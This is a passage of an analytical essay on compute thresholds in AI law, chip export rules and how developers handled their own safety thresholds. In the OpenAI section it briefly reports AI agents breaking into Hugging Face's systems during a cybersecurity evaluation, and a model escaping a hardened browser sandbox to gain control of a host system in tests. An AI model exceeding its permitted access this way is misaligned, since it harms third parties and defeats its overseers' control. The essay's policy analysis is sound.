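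The performance limit itself rose to 21,000, more than four times the original 4,800, although a chip under it still needed a licence, which could be refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, defended the change, saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Raising the limit makes sense if the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, since by late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The same reasoning would not justify raising a halt trigger set at the level where an AI model becomes dangerous, because a model is no less dangerous when other models improve.

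Few H200s reached China at first, and Washington wasn't the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July 2026 he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was issuing its own import licences case by case and required buyers to keep most of their US-approved quota outside the mainland.

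Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Because China is itself restricting imports, there has been little chance to test whether the US export terms for the H200 work.

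### Adding up rented chips

A Chinese company can also avoid the limits on exported chips by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. The bureau released a rule on 16 November 2026, 37 months later.

The new rule is based on total computing capacity, so suppliers can't get around it by redesigning a chip. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of performance on the bureau's usual score, or about 758 H200s. Linked data centres count together, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced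 AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. A company could perhaps rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites, but if it used them together to train one model, the sites would probably count as linked. The bureau can also require a licence by notice when it sees an unacceptable risk.

The limit restricts how much capacity a company can use at once, regardless of how long the company uses it. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million, well above the limit. But 758 H800s, working just as efficiently, could have finished the same training in about 153 days instead of 57. Catching that would require a threshold based on total training computation.

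## Compute thresholds in AI law and the counting of split training

The European Union and three American states have passed AI laws with thresholds based on total training compute. The laws use these thresholds to decide which developers must assess and report the risks of their models, and none of them requires a halt. When a developer trains a model in several stages, someone has to decide which stages count towards the threshold. The drafters of these laws faced this problem, and a halt ladder would raise it too.

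### Counting operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the design of the model. For many large language models,

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

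*C* = *NLHU*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and *U* is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 23 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 234 days.

Legislators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can make this estimate because they must reserve the chips for large training runs in advance. Training compute also combines the model's size and the amount of data in one number. However, the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

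### 10<sup>25</sup> in Europe, 10<sup>26</sup> in three American states

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, but it decides this case by case, and no compute threshold automatically triggers a recall.

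A provider above the threshold may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It has to supply the evidence and carry out its duties while it waits for an answer, and it can't cite the safeguards it has added in its argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still have to carry out the duties.

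The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone who trains and releases one must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds, and the framework must explain which ones it uses.

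New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use materially identical definitions, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Law | Compute above | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum fine or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
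| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Above $500 million | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Above $500 million | Enacted in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

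Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a company can't get below the revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. But revenue doesn't reliably show how much training a company can afford. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s running at half their peak speed would cost about $112 million. A well-funded start-up could pay that before it had any customers, and it would then face only the lighter duties.

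Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The auditor may see unredacted documents, which should make it harder for a developer to misreport how it follows its framework. But the audit applies only to developers above both thresholds, so it won't find a developer that has wrongly placed itself below them.

### One model trained in three stages

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a base model. It then trains the model further in two stages of 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each, perhaps one to make it follow instructions and another to improve its reasoning.

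| Stage | FLOP in this stage | Total so far | Total compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below |
| First further stage | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Below |
| Second further stage | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above |

Each of the three stages falls below 10<sup>25</sup> on its own, but their combined total passes it a third of the way through the last stage. The European Commission uses the combined total. It considers a model's life to begin with the large initial training run and to include everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before or after release.

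The timing of the notice depends on the developer's plans. If the developer intended all three stages from the start, its first estimate would already be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, even if training had not begun. If it decided on the last stage only after seeing how the model performed, the two weeks would run from that decision. The Commission does not have to prove in either case that the developer split the training to avoid the threshold. The European court similarly looks at the combined effects of building projects.

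SB 53 also adds the stages together, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers.) In this example, the total would be 11 percent of California's threshold.

Developers also use compute for work that supports training, and the European Commission covers this in more detail than SB 53 does. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train it on text that another model wrote, and haven't made that text public, they must include the compute used to generate it. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A provider that starts from an existing model's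 weights must include the compute that produced them.

Providers may leave out the compute used for tests, failed experiments and research that helped only by teaching their staff something. In distillation, where a new model is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, they may also leave out the compute used to train the parent. Otherwise, every small model derived from a very large one would itself count as very large. But a distilled model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to develop than its own total includes, so a regulator can't treat a low total as proof of low capability.

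Under the guidelines, providers may also use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while one that reports 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> may have used as little as 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For any report between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines set no safety margin below 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for this, so a provider whose honest estimate is just under the threshold need only keep monitoring its total.

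This uncertainty is much smaller than the factor of 2 in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. It should also be easier to resolve, because an AI developer has its own records of which chips ran and for how long, and the Commission can demand information from the developer. But the developer makes the first measurement, so the Commission has to suspect an error before it asks.

### When another company does the later training

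The Commission did not want every company that adapts someone else's model to take on the duties of a provider, so it set a relative threshold. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations for a model that already carries the heavier duties, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

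In the example above, suppose a second company carries out both later stages as a single modification. It uses 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 37.5 percent of the base model's compute, so it becomes the provider. The base model's compute counts toward its total, which comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and exceeds the main threshold. But if two unrelated companies each carry out one stage, the first uses about 19 percent of the compute behind the model it started from and the second about 16 percent. Neither becomes a provider under the one-third test, so nobody has to notify the Commission, even though the finished model is the same.

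As with the five landowners draining a bog, nobody has evaded the rules. The guidelines also don't explain how to treat successive modifications by one company. The Commission has some room to deal with such cases, because the one-third test is only an indication and the deciding criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. The Commission can also designate the finished model itself.

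For a model trained with exactly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a company could use 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on modifications before it met the one-third threshold, which is about as much compute as all of DeepSeek-V3's training took. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It set the threshold as a proportion of the original training compute because large models take more compute to train than small ones on the same amount of data. That is a fair reason for applying the same fraction to large and small models, but it doesn't show that modifications below a third are harmless.

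SB 53 leaves a similar gap. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. If one company used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and an unrelated company added 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the model would be over the threshold, but on a plain reading neither company would be a frontier developer.

The California law is also weaker on small updates by a single developer. Once a model is over the threshold, the developer must publish a new report only for a "substantially modified" version, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A long series of modest updates might never require a new report. The EU's rules are better suited to gradual change because a provider must assess the risks continuously for as long as the model is in use.

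### More capability from the same compute

Even a correct total across every training stage measures only compute, and developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Past trends suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to a third of its previous level every year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If the trend has held since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer in December 2026 could use about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the Act took effect. A developer that trained every new model with 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would stay below the threshold while its models improved each year as if their compute had tripled.

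Progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and a regulator who relied on the trend would not have predicted the jump.

A model trained with less compute can also be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training done after the base model was built. The company has not published either total, so this is an estimate. If it is right, a halt trigger set between the two totals would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

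The training total also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions. A model that generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer needs about a hundred times as many operations as it would to answer directly, and it may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. The EU rule counts compute meant to improve a model before release, but not the compute customers later use to run it.

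For a model already above 10<sup>25</sup>, this gap does little harm in Europe, because the provider has to keep assessing the model whatever makes it more capable. The gap matters more below the threshold, where the regulator depends on someone noticing that a model performs better than expected for its compute.

### A lower limit, with limits on research

A draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use a compute limit to impose a halt. MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The treaty would begin with the United States and China and prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's.

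| Compute in a training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

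The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article's text. The base model in the worked example would be eight times over the limit. If it already existed when the treaty began, each later stage would be 15 times over the limit on further training. Scher and colleagues added that lower limit because between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models had public weights, which a treaty could not withdraw, but it could try to limit how much anyone improved them.

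The draft doesn't handle split training as clearly as the EU guidelines do. Its limits apply to each run, and it has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. But inspectors would see every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it started, and could refuse to approve the next run in a series.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The American rule on rented chips also restricts capacity, but a company that stayed under its limit could still train a leading model within months. MIRI's cap on unmonitored computing power is low enough that this would take much longer.

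Even so, Scher and colleagues don't think compute limits would stay effective on their own. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds every year, a capability that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take less than 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four years, and the draft leaves training below that level unsupervised. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The head of the technical body could lower the compute limits immediately for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep the change.

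The research limits follow from the arithmetic, but they are much harder to enforce than a limit on the number of operations. A new way of training a medical model may also help to train a general one, so officials would have to decide case by case which work to ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction is controversial and that their numbers are guesses. They accept these drawbacks because they think nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit has to leave a wide margin. Someone who puts the risk much lower would find it hard to justify banning models the size of DeepSeek-V3, which people already use.

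### The case for a first filter

Compute is a good basis for deciding which models to examine, though a weak one for deciding that a model is dangerous. Testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive, and most AI developers are far from building models that have them. A compute threshold lets a small company show with a short calculation that the heavier duties don't apply to it, and lets the regulator learn about a large model before training starts.

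Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. Half-hearted testing can lower a score, but it doesn't change the number of operations the chips performed. Outsiders can check a declared total against chips, electricity and running time, but they learn little from a capability score unless they can repeat the test.

These advantages hold only if a regulator can make exceptions to the compute threshold. The EU can designate smaller models and exempt larger ones that prove unremarkable. The American laws give regulators no equivalent power over a highly capable model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 acknowledges that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

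All these thresholds will also need revision, and it isn't obvious whether they should rise or fall. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The law directs it to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at the frontier of AI development, so the natural recommendation is a higher threshold as leading developers use more compute. The European Commission likewise treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that moves with the most advanced models. A compute threshold for halting development at a fixed level of danger would have to fall, because better training methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

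## What AI developers did as they neared their own thresholds

Under California's law, each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its own safety framework, designs and runs the tests, and interprets the results, so it has plenty of opportunity to stop short of a threshold or explain away a result above it. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have all acted on warning signs before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In other cases, a company judged a worrying model to be just below a threshold, or changed its rules as its models approached one.

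### An uplift of 2.53 against a limit of 2.8

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers.

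That spring Anthropic tested how much its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, describes the method. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

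The group without Claude scored 25 percent, plus or minus 13 points, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13, according to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the model. Anthropic put the ratio between them at 2.53, which was under the limit of 2.8 it had set beforehand for acceptable risk. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was well under the limit at 1.70.

Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, and released Opus 4 with them in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model required them.

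The statistics support its caution, because a trial this small can't distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. If the 13 points describe the spread of scores within each group, and each group had nine people, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.5, and there would be more than a one-in-four chance that the true ratio was above 2.8. If the 13 points are instead the margin of error on each group's average, the ratio would be even less certain.

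Anthropic's policy also required the company to upgrade its protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This is a guard band, a margin below a threshold where a result is treated as having met it. The band had no fixed width, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision, still had to judge how far below was far enough. They could be strict because the protections were ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them even though its previous model didn't need them.

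On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also slightly narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

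### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

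OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology and chemistry if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In July 2025 it applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm, and was treating it as High as a precaution. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in cybersecurity.

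OpenAI released both models with the extra safeguards, and Anthropic did the same with Opus 4, so none of these decisions kept a product off the market. These cases show that developers will declare a threshold early when doing so requires only safeguards they have already built, which is a much smaller burden than a halt would be.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security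 requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model.

Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

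A company determined to stay below Critical could have disputed this evidence, because the perfect score was suspect and one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. OpenAI instead replaced the suspect test with a harder one and accepted the result.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Astra is therefore the closest any model on record has come to its developer's own halt trigger. OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. But the threshold was only part of the reason. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical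 capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for concern. Astra had no part in the break-in, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the company would have paused for the threshold alone.

OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical. Two days after the declaration, having concluded that its safeguards were good enough, it began releasing the model, with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted to selected testers. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring, are meant to catch what the model lets through. OpenAI gave no refusal rate below which it would have held the model back. A developer can thus be candid about what its model can do and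 still resolve doubts about its safeguards in its own favor.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

For each danger, DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a "critical capability level" and sets a lower alert threshold in its tests. The alert should come early enough for DeepMind to respond before a later model reaches the critical level.

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. DeepMind said the model had not reached the critical level, which at the time meant being able to cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. It said a revised model might reach that level within the next few months, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. That August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November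 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold for cybersecurity but still below the critical level.

When Opus 4 came close to its limit, Anthropic applied the full protections for the next level under its guard band. DeepMind's alert leads to closer attention instead, and successive models can stay between the alert level and the threshold for as long as the company judges that they haven't crossed the threshold. That judgement is hard to check, because no laboratory test directly measures how much cheaper a real cyberattack has become. DeepMind deserves credit for choosing to publish its alerts, but outsiders can't tell whether models stay between the two levels for a long time because progress is slow or because the company requires strong proof that they have crossed the threshold.

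### Mythos 5 and a threshold reworded two weeks earlier

Anthropic released its strongest model of mid-2026 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners and had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It was harder to judge whether the model had also reached CB-2, the threshold for help with new ones.

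In its 9 June *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Fourteen days earlier, Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the old wording, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in mid-November, contains the new one.

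| | Wording from February 2026 | Wording from 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Harm the weapon could cause | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

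The change raised the level of help a model must give to meet the threshold, from significant help to replacing a world-class specialist, but lowered the required severity of the weapon. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to the help described in the February wording. But that wording also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, and evidence that a model gives attackers significant help doesn't establish that they could build one. The published summary doesn't include enough information to tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

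Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and the new text is certainly more precise. But the company probably had early results for Mythos 5 by then. A developer that rewrites a threshold after seeing a model's results will appear to be fitting the threshold to the model, even when its reasons are good. Similarly, in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, people argued about the conversion formula after they knew which tests it would classify as violations.

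*Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card, provides some evidence on the new wording. It describes a tabletop study in which teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. If the notes are accurate, the model was already replacing some expertise. But the study involved planning rather than laboratory work, and ordinary specialists are not among the few hundred people the threshold refers to.

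Anthropic had only a limited incentive to avoid CB-2. Crossing it would not have stopped development. At that level, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and it had already given Fable 5 broader biology safeguards. But Anthropic would also have had to discuss in its next risk report whether it met the standard it recommends to the whole industry, which for CB-2 probably means security strong enough to resist well-funded, professional attackers. Falling short would have been embarrassing but would not have required a pause.

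### Changing what a threshold requires

A developer that can change what a threshold triggers doesn't have to stay below it to keep going. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. In the new policy, it separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

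Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match them before it continues.

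In both situations, "highly capable" means a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would not have to delay anything if a model crossed only CB-2. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but a company can say that without having a policy.

Its reason for the change is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. If the most careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument about any promise that a single company makes, but it applies whenever a competitor is close behind, which in AI is nearly always. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, giving itself the option to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

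The timing is suspicious here too, because two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic had said that one of its thresholds for AI research was becoming difficult to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. But a company doesn't rewrite a policy of this length in two weeks, and Anthropic could have made the same argument about competitors if its models had been further from the threshold.

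Some earlier changes were smaller. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a threshold that required stronger safeguards. Under the new policy, that ability led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Two months later it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of breaking the promise in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated. Anthropic had by then published thresholds for capabilities beyond ASL-3, and it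 said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Defining the tests in advance, as it had once promised, would have made that finding easier to check.

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Not all the changes weakened it. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic also publishes a log of changes, without which most of these revisions would be hard to trace. No outsider can veto changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose and the board approves after consulting the trust.

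### How large a step requires a full test

Developers have also had to decide which releases are big enough to need full testing. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency, so doubling both quadruples it.

The 2023 policy also had a safety buffer. Anthropic was to design its tests so that a model would set off a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. A model that only just avoided the warning would reach two-thirds of the dangerous level after a fourfold increase, and Anthropic would then have to test again. No model could therefore cross the whole gap between two tests, provided that the company could locate the dangerous level accurately.

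In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer in its earlier policy, because nobody could predict confidently how capabilities would grow with compute. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. The revised policy dropped the buffer and allowed six months of improvements after initial training to accumulate before a new assessment, instead of three. Anthropic said staff had been forced to rush tests under the three-month interval when they could have been improving them.

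How much a model can gain between tests depends on the pace of progress. To illustrate one of its definitions, Anthropic uses a baseline in which compute and efficiency each grow threefold over a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. It describes twice that rate of progress as 81-fold growth.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Gain in three months | Gain in six months | Time to a fourfold gain |
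|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.7 times | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 81 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3.8 months |

At the baseline rate, the six-month limit comes first and allows a threefold gain between full assessments. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold limit would come first, after less than four months. A rule with both limits therefore works better for both slow and fast progress than a rule with only one.

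Anthropic measured both limits from the last model it had fully assessed, so the trigger was cumulative and would catch a gain split into small releases. The company first applied it in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1, released about eleven weeks after Opus 4. It judged that the model met neither limit but ran a set of safety tests anyway. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum to the earlier system card, reports those tests.

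Anthropic's current policy sets no number for how large an increase in capability requires an extra risk analysis. The company publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. An analysis in a system card counts, so each new card can raise the baseline for the next release. A series of modest releases, each with its own card, might never require the extra analysis. The regular risk reports limit this problem, because even a model reached through small steps must appear in one within about six months.

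Anthropic has not used small capability steps to avoid writing system cards. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, although it considered that model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". The company's head of safety systems later added that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, or introduce new ways of using AI. The decision was defensible by that standard, but the developer decides what counts as the frontier, and the public has to accept that decision without the test results needed to check it.

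Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is harder to defend. It was Google's most capable model, and the company released it publicly about three weeks before publishing a safety report. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and did not mention the size of the capability gain in its explanation. A rule based on capability gains would have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro unless it exempted experimental releases.

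### One model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

Even a fully tested model doesn't have a single true score. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent on another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

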